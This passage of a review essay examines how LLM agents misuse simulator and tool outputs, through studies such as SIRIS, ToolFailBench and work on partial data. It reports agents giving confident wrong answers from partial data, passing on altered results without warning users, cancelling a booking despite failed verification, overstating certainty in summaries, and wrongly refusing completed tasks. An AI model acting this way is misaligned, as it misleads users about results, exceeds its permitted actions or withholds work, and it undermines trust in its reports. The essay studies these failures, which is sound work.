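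Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the status line would make a model reject a good result. When Liu and colleagues added a strict instruction to check each task and stop if anything was wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly held back on 40.7% of the tasks it should have completed, up from 18.8%. Their instruction was much broader than a status line, but a developer should test any such rule on successful runs too.

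### Partial results

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied longer tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They made one tool fail in each task and usually left the agent another way to find the answer. Across 2,100 runs, the four agents gave a confident answer that was wrong or unsupported in 6% to 26% of cases.

The most dangerous fault returned partial data as if it were complete. It led to such answers in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied access. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the correct total was 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*, meaning that the agent accepts the damaged data when it first sees them and bases its answer on them.

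The two studies seem to disagree about incomplete data, which was the least harmful silent failure in Sethi and colleagues' test. This is probably because the reply in that test stopped before the requested value, leaving nothing to report, whereas a total can still be calculated from half a sales table.

The studies also differ on clear errors. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest replies after such errors when they used their main instructions. Kaynar's agents kept working after an error, which gave them more chances to go wrong, and the study counts any wrong figure as a fabrication, including ordinary mistakes. An agent may also continue a task despite a clear error. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.5 had to verify a traveller before cancelling a booking. It called the verification tool five times, got an error each time and cancelled the booking anyway.

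Telling agents to be honest didn't solve the problem of partial data. Kaynar and colleagues instructed agents to report missing data and never invent a value. Wrong or unsupported answers fell from 15% to 6% of runs after access denials, but went from 38% to 40% with partial data. The instruction doesn't help when an agent hasn't noticed that data is missing. Reasoning in writing helped somewhat. When the researchers prevented it, the rate with partial data rose to 52%.

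### Simulators that exit normally without an answer

A simulator can also fail without reporting an error. Many solvers improve a trial solution step by step until it converges, meaning the remaining error falls below a set tolerance. Some programs stop after a maximum number of steps, write out whatever they have, and return exit code zero, which normally tells the operating system that the program succeeded, even if the solution hasn't converged.

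Suppose the epidemic program hits a time limit on day 60, saves its table and exits normally. With contacts unchanged, the largest share infected in the table is 3.5%, on the last day. An agent that looks for the maximum would report a peak of 3,500 people. The true peak is 15,300 people, about a month later. Every number in the table is correct, so this case is more like the half-read sales table than an error message.

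Developers can prevent this by checking the run in ordinary code before the LLM sees any results. For the epidemic, the code would compare the last day in the table with the requested duration and, if the run stopped early, return "error: stopped on day 60 of 365" instead of the table. For other simulators, it could check that the solver met its tolerance, that every requested output exists, and that the files aren't left over from an earlier run. Sethi and colleagues suggest turning silent failures into reported ones before they reach the model, but they didn't test this.

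Kaynar and colleagues came close to testing this in an experiment where the same tool failed at the same point in a task and only its output varied. When the tool returned misleading partial data, 35.2% of runs ended in a wrong or unsupported answer and 42.0% in a correct one. When it returned a plain statement that the data was unavailable, those figures were 16.0% and 60.5%. Withholding the partial data therefore made the agents both more honest and more accurate, presumably because they looked for another source. A simulator may offer no other source, in which case the best result is for the agent to report the failure honestly.

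Exit codes alone are not enough for such a check. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) describes an agent for the MOOSE simulator that uses the exit code to decide where results go next and also checks whether the run reached the requested time. The second check would catch the epidemic run that stopped on day 60. A separate agent assesses whether a completed run is physically credible.

The LLM shouldn't decide whether a result has converged, even when it has the numbers. In an example from *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark of LLMs that run physics simulations, a model was refining a simulation's grid until the error met a tolerance of 0.0003. After nine refinements, the error was 0.000307. The model reported that this met the tolerance and stopped. The difference was tiny and may not have mattered, but a comparison in code would have shown that the error was still too large.

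*An LLM-Orchestrated Agent for Directional-Coupler Design with Self-Consistent Eigenmode and FDTD Validation* (2026) separates these jobs. The agent designs a component that splits light between two channels on a chip. The LLM can propose ending the search, but only code can certify that a design has converged and choose which design to return. If the LLM proposes stopping too early, the user may miss out on a better design, but the LLM can't label an unfinished one as converged.

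### When memory displaces a correct result

A model can also receive a correct result and still report a different number. Suppose 30% of the town is immune before the epidemic starts. With the same infection and recovery rates, the simulator returns a peak of 3.2%. The model may have seen many textbook epidemics with $R_0 = 2$ and a peak of about 15%, and it might report 15% instead.

In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to use a correct tool result. They asked five small open models 542 factual questions without a tool, to find out what each model would answer from memory, then asked again with a tool result they knew to be right or wrong. When the remembered answer was wrong and the tool was right, the four models trained to follow instructions gave the tool's answer in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases. In the remaining cases, roughly 7% to 14%,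 they did not use the correct result, though they did not always give the remembered answer instead. The same models made the opposite mistake, accepting a wrong tool result, much more often.

ToolFailBench includes larger and newer models. Soni made each tool return a value different from the one a model was likely to remember, such as an unexpected share price. Except for two Llama models, the models called the tool but didn't use its value in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B did this less often than it skipped the call. Llama-3.1-8B ignored the result in 30.4% of tasks.

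Models ignored tool results most often in finance. By an automatic check of the answers, the typical model ignored 12.24% of financial results, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models may use share prices and company values they remember instead of the tool's figures. This is plausible, but Soni didn't measure what each model remembered. The automatic check can also mark a correct answer as wrong if the model phrases the value differently.

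An older test, reported by Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026) in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, gives a much higher figure. Models answered each question once from memory and once with tools, then chose between the two answers if they differed. Conflicts were most common in mathematics and science. When only the tool-based answer was right, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B chose the answer from memory about 40% of the time.

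This doesn't mean those models discard 40% of correct tool results. For GPT-4o, only 7.2% of all questions produced a conflict in which the tool was right, so preferring memory would have made it answer about 3% of the questions wrong. Showing the two answers side by side may also have made the remembered one look more credible than it would in an ordinary tool call.

None of these tests used a simulator. A simulator's output usually depends on details of the case, such as a town's existing immunity, so there may be no remembered figure to replace it. Displacement seems most likely when a case resembles a textbook one but differs in a detail that changes the result, as in the partly immune town. Some PHREEQC agents saw the right value and chose another, but this is weak evidence of displacement because many of them had only cut off digits.

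Making models more sceptical of tools could make displacement worse. Varlamov and colleagues trained the Mistral model on examples that rewarded following correct tool results and rejecting wrong ones. After training, when the tool was wrong and the model's remembered answer was correct, it kept its answer 53.4% of the time, up from 10.9%. But when the tool was right and its memory was wrong, it followed the tool 57.9% of the time, down from 86.0%.

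## When the simulator itself is wrong for the question

If the health officer's agent runs the epidemic simulator a thousand times on the same inputs, it gets a peak of 15.3% every time. The agreement confirms that the program is deterministic, but it is no evidence that 15.3% of the town would be infected at once. Every run uses the same assumptions, so it repeats any mistake in them. Entering the right inputs and reading the output carefully don't correct an error in the simulator itself.

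Verification and validation provide evidence of a simulator's accuracy that rerunning the same inputs does not. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) describes verification as measuring how accurately a program solves its model's equations, for instance by running problems with known solutions. Validation measures how well the model represents the real world for its intended use, which requires comparing its results with observations.

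*PRAXIS-VirtualCell* (Ma and Jiang, 2026) builds this distinction into an agent that runs simulated experiments on living cells. The LLM can't produce or change any numbers, and the software records a successful repeat as evidence of technical reproducibility, never of biological validity. One of the system's models predicts how well yeast grows after losing a gene. Across 2,886 combinations of gene and growth condition, the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings was 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Part of the mismatch may come from the measurements, which combine several yeast strains. Still, an agent could report this model's output accurately and tell a biologist almost nothing about which genes matter.

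### Where the errors come from

The epidemic model shows how large such errors can be if its equations don't suit the disease. The SIR model assumes that nobody gets infected twice, so it predicts a single wave that dies out. If recovery gave no immunity, the same infection and recovery rates would eventually leave half the town infected at any given time.

The model may also omit a mechanism. It assumes that all residents mix equally, but suppose the town consists of two equal-sized districts that hardly mix, and the disease reaches one only after the wave in the other has passed. Infections would then peak at 15.3% of each district's residents, but at only 7.7% of the town's. The share ever infected would still be 79.7%, so the simulator would be right about the total but predict a peak about twice as high as the real one. For this reason, the National Research Council recommends assessing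 a model separately for each quantity it is used to predict.

Calibration, or estimating a model's parameters from measurements, is another source of error. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - \gamma$ per day. Growth is therefore the same with $\beta = 0.20$ and $\gamma = 0.10$ as with $\beta = 0.30$ and $\gamma = 0.20$, and a modeler can't tell the two pairs apart from the first weeks of case counts. But the epidemic peaks with 15.3% of the population infected at once under the first pair and 6.3% under the second. *From FAIR to CURE* (2025), a set of guidelines for biological models, recommends checking parameter estimates by comparing competing models or by cross-validation, which tests the fitted model on data left out of the fitting.

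The error from ten-day steps raised the peak to a plausible 18.8%, but numerical errors can be far worse. With thirty-day steps, the same crude program becomes unstable, and by day 210 it calculates that −21% of the town is susceptible.

Finally, a model that worked in the conditions where people tested it may fail in new ones. If researchers had checked the epidemic model only in winters when residents behaved normally, they would have learned little about how well it predicts a winter with a 25% cut in contacts. It is also hard to stay inside the tested range. The National Research Council points out that complex problems have so many parameters that almost any new case differs from all the tested ones in some way.

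*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) concludes that using a simulator to check an LLM's plans guarantees nothing until someone has measured the simulator's error against real outcomes.

### When a wrong number still gives the right decision

An inaccurate simulator can still be good enough for a decision. The standard SIR model assumes that residents never change their behaviour. Suppose instead that they see fewer people as infections rise, so that contacts halve when 10% of the town is infected. Modelling this by dividing $\beta$ by $1 + 10i$ makes the peaks much lower.

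| Model | Peak with no official cut | Peak with a 25% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SIR | 15.3% | 6.3% |
| SIR with residents reacting to infections | 5.2% | 2.4% |

The standard model overstates the peak for both options, but it still correctly shows the officer which one is lower. If the officer instead asks whether the town needs the cut to keep the peak below 10%, the same overestimate leads to the wrong answer, that the cut is necessary.

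*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs can tell such cases apart, using problems about the computer systems that run LLMs for many users at once. Engineers use simulators to compare designs for these systems because trying each design on real hardware is expensive. The researchers took one such simulator as the reference and made seven altered copies, each with one computation changed. Two copies understated how much earlier work a machine could reuse, one left out competition for a network connection, and four miscalculated how long a processing step takes.

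For each alteration, the researchers found pairs of workloads for which the altered simulator recommends the same one of four designs. In each pair, the reference simulator also recommends that design for one workload (an *upheld* problem) but recommends a different design for the other (an *overturned* problem). The final set had 29 pairs, or 58 problems.

One pair concerns the network. After a GPU processes a user's prompt, the system can generate the answer on the same GPU or on another one. Using another GPU spreads the work but requires sending data across the network. In the real specification, all transfers leaving a GPU share one connection, so simultaneous transfers wait for each other. The altered simulator gives every transfer its own connection. The next table shows the time within which 95% of requests finish for the two fastest designs.

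| Workload | Design | Altered simulator | Reference simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transfers (upheld) | Spread answers over other GPUs | 2.826 s | 3.030 s |
| | Keep answers on the same GPU | 3.465 s | 3.465 s |
| Larger transfers (overturned) | Spread answers over other GPUs | 1.649 s | 2.056 s |
| | Keep answers on the same GPU | 1.816 s | 1.816 s |

The altered simulator ranks spreading the work higher for both smaller and larger transfers. The delay it leaves out is too short to matter for smaller transfers, but including it would reverse the ranking for larger ones.

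### The SIRIS scores

Thirteen models from the GPT, Grok and Gemini families attempted every problem three times. They could read the system's specification and the simulator's code, cost data, predictions and execution records, but they couldn't run or change anything. Nobody told them the simulator had a flaw.

If $U$ is a model's percentage of correct choices on upheld problems and $O$ its percentage on overturned ones, then its *judgment* and *disposition* are

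$$J = \frac{U + O}{2}, \qquad D = \frac{U - O}{2}.$$

A model that always follows the simulator gets every upheld problem right and every overturned one wrong, so it scores $J = 50$ and $D = +50$. A model that always rejects the recommendation also scores at most $J = 50$, so a high $J$ requires telling the two kinds of problem apart. $D$ is positive when the model does better on problems where it should follow the recommendation, and negative when it does better on problems where it should not.

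| Model | $U$ | $O$ | $J$ | $D$ | Both problems of a pair right, of 87 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92 | 99 | 95 | −3 | 79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79 | 93 | 86 | −7 | 65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77 | 56 | 67 | +10 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94 | 37 | 66 | +29 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 39 | 63 | +24 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82 | 45 | 63 | +18 | 30 |
| Grok 4.6 | 95 | 30 | 63 | +33 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97 | 23 | 60 | +37 | 20 |
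| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 | 18 | 59 | +40 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83 | 22 | 52 | +30 | 14 |
| Grok 4.5 | 100 | 2 | 51 | +49 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97 | 6 | 51 | +45 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99 | 0 | 49 | +49 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 100 with the unaltered simulator. With the flawed versions, Astra's score fell only slightly, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell by 14 points. Ten of the other eleven models also scored at least 97 with the unaltered simulator, but none of the eleven scored above 67 with the flawed versions. Testing with only the unaltered simulator would have missed most of these differences.

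Without a simulator, the models scored between 20 and 37, close to the 25 expected from guessing. Even a flawed simulator raised every model's score. But much of that gain came from the test's design, because half of the flawed simulator's recommendations were correct and a model could score 50 by following them all.

The problems may be easier than real ones because a careful reader could find each flaw by comparing the simulator's code with the specification. A real simulator's code may be secret, and perhaps nobody has written down the mechanism it omits. The study also covers only one field and treats the reference simulator's answer as correct, although that simulator is imperfect too.

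### Why spotting the flaw wasn't enough

The model identified the planted flaw in 1,238 responses but still chose the wrong design in 319 of them (26%). It kept a recommendation it should have dropped in 190 cases, dropped one it should have kept in 102, and replaced one wrong design with another in 27.

The network problem shows how this happens. On the upheld workload, GPT-6.1 Sol found the missing delay and estimated its effect. It put the corrected time at about 3.03 seconds, almost exactly the reference value, and saw that spreading the work was still faster. Gemini 3.8 Flash also found the missing delay, but it predicted "severe contention" without estimating the delay and switched to the slower design. On the overturned workload, Gemini estimated the delay, at 2.02 seconds in total against a true 2.056, and chose correctly.

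A flaw in the simulator makes its numbers wrong but doesn't necessarily change which option is best. To check whether it does, the agent has to work out how much the flaw changes each option's result and compare that with the gap between the results.

Hwang and colleagues told three models to read the simulator's code and check it against the specification before recommending anything. With this instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the flaw in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112. It solved 59 overturned problems, up from 34, but only 60 upheld ones, down from 76, so $J$ rose by just 5 points. GPT-5.6 Luna also found more flaws, but its $J$ fell slightly. The instruction itself may have suggested that something was wrong with the simulator.

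The scores in the table above also include a review turn. After each model's first recommendation, the researchers asked it to review its choice and name any limitation that mattered. They gave it no new information, but it could open files it had skipped. Each count in the next table is out of 87.

| Model | Upheld problems right, before and after review | Overturned problems right, before and after review | Change in $J$ |
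|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 → 80 | 86 → 86 | +7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57 → 69 | 80 → 81 | +7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86 → 76 | 3 → 34 | +12 |
| Grok 4.7 | 67 → 67 | 35 → 49 | +8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87 → 72 | 2 → 19 | +1 |

The two strongest models had at first rejected too many sound recommendations, and the review mainly led them to restore these. GPT-5.6 Sol had followed the simulator with almost no scrutiny. Its review corrected 31 choices and made 10 correct ones wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra's review corrected 17 choices but introduced 15 new errors, a net gain of only two.

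In a smaller experiment, a more specific review request worked better. The models were instructed to compare the flaw's effect on each design, and not to keep or drop a recommendation merely because a flaw existed. They solved both problems of a pair in 74 of 120 attempts, compared with 61 of 120 under the ordinary review. In the first half of the experiment, they found about as many flaws as before but made fewer wrong choices after finding them. The experiment covered only ten pairs, but developers could easily try the same wording with other simulators.

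### Accepting results the model has reason to doubt

A model may also report a result after identifying it as wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a code executor and asked them to solve 300 arithmetic problems. After each successful execution, the researchers secretly multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2. In half of the problems, they also reversed the sign of each number.

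The models gave an altered number as their final answer in 35.5% of runs, although they got 85.3% of the problems right without the tool. Even on problems that a model could reliably solve alone, it adopted the altered number 33.5% of the time. Across all runs, the rate ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano.

Models were better at rejecting results that looked odd. They accepted 14.7% of the numbers with a reversed sign but 56.3% of those with the right sign. They also accepted wrong answers more often for logarithms (57.1%) than for addition (13.0%), probably because they were less able to estimate the answer themselves.

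Some models' written reasoning referred to the problem. When Qwen3-235B in thinking mode used an altered number, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96.0% of the time and contained the correct answer 64.2% of the time. But across this test and a second one with larger errors, only 1.6% of the final answers that used an altered number warned the user about the tool.

The models seem to have adopted altered numbers more often because they came from a tool. Six of the models adopted 40.2% of the altered numbers when the executor returned them, but only 1.8% when the same numbers came in a user message. The comparison isn't perfect, because in the second case the models had no tool and had to work out the answer themselves.

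The exact rates found with the code executor don't apply to a simulator. The executor's errors were artificial, whereas a simulator's errors come from its assumptions and numerical methods. A model can also often check simple arithmetic without a tool, but it usually can't predict what a reservoir simulator should return. The tendency to pass on a doubtful result probably still exists with a simulator, and it may be stronger because the model has less to compare the result with.

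Instructions to check the output helped somewhat. Yang and colleagues told the same six models to compare each result with what they already knew, which lowered the adoption rate from 40.2% to 31.2%. Telling them to investigate conflicts with further tool calls lowered it to 30.4%. Neither instruction reduced accuracy when the tool worked properly. The effect depended on the model. The instruction to investigate lowered GPT-5.4 nano's rate from 60.4% to 31.3% but made no difference to Gemma-4-31B's.

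Rerunning the same program could not expose the fault in this experiment, because the researchers used the same factor throughout each problem and the program returned the same wrong number each time. An agent could have exposed the fault by printing the number 1 and seeing, say, 1.3. The equivalent check for the epidemic simulator is to run a case with a known answer, such as the 15.3% peak for $R_0 = 2$. That would reveal a programming or numerical error, but not a missing mechanism such as residents changing their behaviour.

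### Whether the agent should be allowed to overrule the simulator

If an agent may use only the simulator's output, it can't object to an implausible result, so it would have to tell the health officer that minus 21% of the town is susceptible. But if it may also use its own knowledge, it can overrule a simulator that is right. In SIRIS, Grok 4.7 made 18 errors with the unaltered simulator. In each, it questioned sound cost data and abandoned the correct design.

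*When the Tool Decides* (2026) tested agents that used a tool to predict labels for items in a network. Agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters agreed with the tool at least 96% of the time. In some networks, the 7-billion-parameter agent could have done better by using the labels of neighbouring items, which gave 81% accuracy compared with the tool's 71%. An agent with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with the tool only 60% of the time, but disagreeing made it 12 to 28 percentage points less accurate than the tool.

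Whether an agent should be free to overrule a simulator depends on how often the simulator's flaws matter. Suppose the simulator has a flaw, and let $q$ be the share of questions where that flaw makes its recommendation wrong. Always following the simulator is right in a share $1 - q$ of cases. With $U$ and $O$ written as fractions, a model that uses its own judgment is right in a share $(1-q)U + qO$. Its judgment is the better policy when

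$$q > \frac{1 - U}{1 - U + O}.$$

This threshold, calculated from the SIRIS results, is about 8% for GPT-6 Astra, 29% for Grok 4.7 and 44% for GPT-5.6 Terra. If a flaw spoiled 20% of the simulator's recommendations, the town would do better if Astra could overrule the simulator and the other two models could not. The calculation treats all errors as equally costly and assumes that the models would judge other simulators as well as they judged this one.

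SIRIS set $q$ at 50% by design. For a well-tested simulator answering routine questions, $q$ is probably much lower. It could be higher when an agent searches many designs for the best simulated score, because such a search may favour designs that exploit the simulator's flaws, as Hwang and colleagues point out.

One way to avoid an all-or-nothing choice is for the agent to always report the simulator's figure and state any doubts separately, with an estimate of how much they might change the result. A person could then decide what to do. This keeps a mistaken objection from replacing a correct number, but the agent has to be told to raise its doubts, since models rarely warn users on their own.

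Ma and Jiang instead let ordinary software decide when a result is usable. Each biological model comes with a record of the organisms, conditions and kinds of experiment it supports, and of the evidence for its accuracy. The software checks every request against this record. If a request falls outside the model's scope, the system returns no number, and the LLM can't override that decision or make up a substitute. The user can still receive a prediction that lacks enough evidence, but it is labelled as unvalidated. People can inspect the evidence behind a refusal, but only if someone has collected it, and the record will not include flaws that nobody knows about.

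### Questions that don't need a simulation

An agent also needs some knowledge of its own to recognise when simulation is the wrong method. In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, Davis and Marcus (2014) argue that people can't do all their everyday physical reasoning by mental simulation. Several of their reasons also apply to computer simulators.

A simple rule can answer some questions better than a simulator. If someone shakes a closed box, the objects inside stay inside, and simulating every collision would only add work and chances for error. If nobody on an island has a disease and nobody can bring it there, there will be no outbreak, whatever the infection rate.

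A simulation also needs a complete starting state, while people often reason from very little information. Davis and Marcus give the example of an eel in a closed fish tank. Anyone can conclude that the eel will stay in the tank, but simulating it would require a model of how eels swim. An agent that had to use a simulator would have to invent the missing details, and the output would be as precise as if those details were known.

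Simulators are also best at predicting what follows from a given starting point. If the health officer asks why infections rose in March, one run of the SIR model can show that a particular infection rate would produce such a rise, but it can't rule out other causes.

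## Conclusions that go further than the simulation

The agent's answer can claim more than the runs support, even when the simulator suits the question and the agent copies every number correctly. Suppose the agent tells the health officer, "Cutting contacts by 25% will reduce the epidemic by 59%, to a peak of 6.3%." These figures match the two original runs, in which the peak fell from 15.3% of the town to 6.3%, a 59% drop.

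The officer could still easily misunderstand this. "Reduce the epidemic by 59%" sounds as if 59% fewer people would catch the disease, but the share ever infected falls from 79.7% to 58.3%, a drop of only 27%. The agent has picked the more impressive of two correct results. The word "will" also presents a result about the SIR model as a prediction about a real town.

The answer also omits the assumption that the cut lasts for the whole epidemic. In the run where residents went back to normal after 60 days, the later peak was 15.3%. An agent that ran both versions and reported only the favourable one would mislead the officer, even if every number it gave was correct.

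### A figure without its range

The runs assumed an $R_0$ of exactly 2.0. Suppose the town's data only narrow it down to somewhere between 1.8 and 2.2.

| $R_0$ before the cut | Peak, contacts unchanged | Peak, contacts cut by 25% | Fall in the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 11.8% | 3.7% | 69% |
| 2.0 | 15.3% | 6.3% | 59% |
| 2.2 | 18.7% | 9.0% | 52% |

The figure of 15.3% is therefore more precise than the data support, since they are compatible with anything from 11,800 to 18,700 people infected at once. The conclusion that the cut lowers the peak is safer than any of the percentages, because it holds at every value of $R_0$ in the table. To find the range, the agent has to vary the inputs and rerun the simulator, which is quick for an SIR model but slow when each run takes a day.

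A better answer would be: "In a model where everyone mixes equally, a cut that lasts the whole epidemic lowers the peak from about 12–19% of the town to about 4–9%. It lowers total infections by much less." This answer is longer and less impressive, and its ranges still reflect only the uncertainty in $R_0$.

### A cause the runs did not isolate

Suppose the town combines the contact cut with a rule that sick residents isolate, which shortens the average time they can infect others from ten days to eight. The recovery rate $\gamma$ in the model then rises from 0.10 to 0.125.

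| Measures | $R_0$ | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 15.3% |
| Contact cut only | 1.5 | 6.3% |
| Isolation only | 1.6 | 8.1% |
| Both | 1.2 | 1.5% |

If the agent runs only the cases with no measures and with both, it can conclude that the two measures together lower the peak from 15.3% to 1.5%, but not that the contact cut was responsible. Running each measure alone helps, but the separate reductions don't add up to the combined one. The contact cut alone lowers the peak by 9.0 points and isolation alone by 7.2, for a total of 16.2 points, which is more than the original peak.

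Current models can recognise when evidence for a cause is weak, but they mostly stop mentioning that weakness when the user wants advice. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, correlations between organisations' use of generative AI and their outcomes. None of the six scenarios justified a causal conclusion. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal conclusion in 92% to 100% of trials, but when asked for practical advice about the same data, they withheld one in only 7% to 18%. Of the 200 responses to prompts requesting a concrete recommendation or a rationale for one, only one was still cautious about causation.

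Asking the model to reconsider its judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships" raised the rate back to between 71% and 100%. A developer could easily add this step, but the study can't show whether it would also make a model doubt a cause that the evidence does establish. No scenario contained such a cause, but simulators can establish them, at least within the simulation. If two runs differ only in the contact rate, the contact rate caused any difference in their results.

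### What models change when they summarise

A grounded agent ends its work by summarising, and LLMs tend to broaden and strengthen what they summarise. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether each summary dropped the quantity or group that a result applied to, moved a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. In the epidemic example, an agent might turn "the cut lowered the peak in both runs" into "contact cuts lower epidemic peaks" or "the town should cut contacts".

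Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this sort. The next table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy had the opposite effect in most models. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in three of the models' summaries of full medical articles as in human experts' summaries of the same articles. These models are now old, and the method counts some harmless changes, such as a switch to the present tense that misleads no one. In a summary of simulation results, dropping the words "in the model" would matter more than changing the tense.

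More recent models also make claims sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase or simplify single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one case, a report listed lung disease as a possible explanation for something on an X-ray, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the stated certainty as to lower it. An LLM judged these changes. Its judgments were closer to the average human judgment than a typical person's were, though people often disagreed with one another.

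The effect can grow with repetition. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This is a concern when one agent interprets the simulator's output, another combines the interpretations and a third writes the answer, because each step adds a paraphrase.

Lowering the temperature isn't a dependable fix. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at temperature 0 and recommend that setting. But Belem and colleagues found that models overstated certainty more often when they always chose the most probable next token, which is much the same as temperature 0. In their study, prompting models to preserve certainty reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

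### Specific answers and correct answers

*LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, from August 2026, describes a system that tries to earn its causal claims. Researchers at the University of Stuttgart and AstraZeneca built it to improve the crystallization of drugs. Given a baseline set of process conditions $\mathbf{x}$ and a goal, such as a certain crystal size, the agents change one condition by an amount $\delta$ and keep the others fixed:

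$$\mathbf{x}' = (x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(i)} + \delta, \dots, x^{(n)}).$$

They then compare the simulator's results for $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$. Five LLM agents, all using GPT-4o, analyse the request, plan the comparisons, write the simulator calls, interpret the plots and write the answer. An ordinary program runs the simulations.

The researchers tested the system on five tasks. They counted uncertain expressions in the answers, and two senior specialists rated the results for correctness and helpfulness.

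| System | Uncertain expressions per 1,000 words | Correctness, 1 to 5 | Helpfulness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 13.7 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Without analysis of the request | 17.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Without simulation | 51.3 | Below 3 | Below 3 |
| GPT-4o alone | 57.1 | Below 3 | Below 3 |

The count of uncertain expressions measures how specific an answer is, not whether it is correct. It includes words such as "may", "if" and "would", and even ranges such as "5 to 10 °C". "The peak is 15.3%" therefore scores better than "the peak would be 11.8% to 18.7% if $R_0$ is between 1.8 and 2.2", though only the second statement fits the data. Training or selecting agents for low counts would reward overconfidence.

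The specialists' ratings are better evidence, and they strongly favour the versions with simulation. But they cover only five tasks, and the specialists rated correctness by how well the results matched their own experience, so a surprising but accurate finding could lose marks. They also reviewed the full reasoning, which would have shown them whether a simulation had been run.

In one published example, simulation runs corrected a plausible guess, but the agent's recommendation went beyond the runs. An engineer wanted crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. GPT-4o alone suggested slowing the cooling from 5.25 to 3 °C per hour to get larger crystals, but in the simulations the faster rate gave larger crystals. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* presents the full system's reply as precise and grounded in evidence. However, the system recommends cooling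 faster than 5.25 °C per hour and cites results only for 3.0 and 5.25. It doesn't give the crystal size at either rate, so the engineer can't tell how far the process is from the target.

Extending a trend like this is risky. In the epidemic, cutting contact by 25% lowers the peak by 9.0 points. If cutting it by 50% lowered the peak by twice as much, the peak would be −2.7%, which is impossible. The agent could have avoided the problem by running the simulation once more at the rate it recommended.

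The simulation results supported 76% of the full system's hypotheses and showed the process moving closer to the goal. The metrics don't measure whether the final answers mentioned the other 24%. An agent that reports only its successful experiments can make a process seem easier to improve than it is.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Instead of writing an answer from simulation results, an agent can draft one first and then test its parts. Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *SimulRAG*, developed this approach for questions whose answers have to combine several claims. The name refers to retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches outside information for an LLM to use. SimulRAG fetches simulator output, as follows:

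1. An LLM writes five different draft answers without using the simulator.
2. It splits each draft into short claims that can stand alone, then merges the duplicates.
3. The software estimates its confidence in each claim from how well the drafts support it.
4. If confidence is below a threshold, an LLM reads the simulator's handbook and judges whether the simulator could test the claim.
5. The system runs the simulator and turns the output into text. An LLM compares each selected claim with that text and keeps it, corrects it or leaves it undecided.
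6. An LLM writes the final answer from the claims whose confidence is high enough.

To estimate confidence, the software draws a network that links every claim to the drafts supporting it. When all the parts of the network are connected, the confidence of a claim $c$ is

$$\mathrm{conf}(c) = \frac{n-1}{\sum_u d(c,u)},$$

where $n$ is the number of drafts and claims together, and $d(c,u)$ is the number of links on the shortest path from $c$ to another draft or claim $u$. Suppose five drafts about the epidemic contain ten different claims. If all five say that the hospital would cope, that claim is one link from each draft and two from each of the nine other claims. Its confidence is $14/23$, or 0.61. A claim found in only one draft is further from everything else and might score 0.34.

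Xu and colleagues set the threshold for checking at 0.4. Their method would therefore check the claim from the single draft but leave the claim about the hospital in the answer, unchecked and unchanged. The SIR model contains no hospital, so the only support for that claim is that the LLM repeated it. Drafts can repeat the same mistake, and in that case their agreement is poor evidence that a claim is correct.

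An undecided claim also keeps its original wording, and only the final confidence threshold can remove it. That threshold is 0.4 as well, so a claim doubtful enough to check should be removed if the simulator can't settle it. The method's written description works this way, but the published pseudocode raises the confidence of every selected claim to 1 after the check, which would let undecided claims through.

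When the simulator does settle a claim, the LLM has instructions to treat the output as completely correct. These instructions would be unsafe with a flawed simulator like those in SIRIS, and they encourage the LLM to state simulated results as facts.

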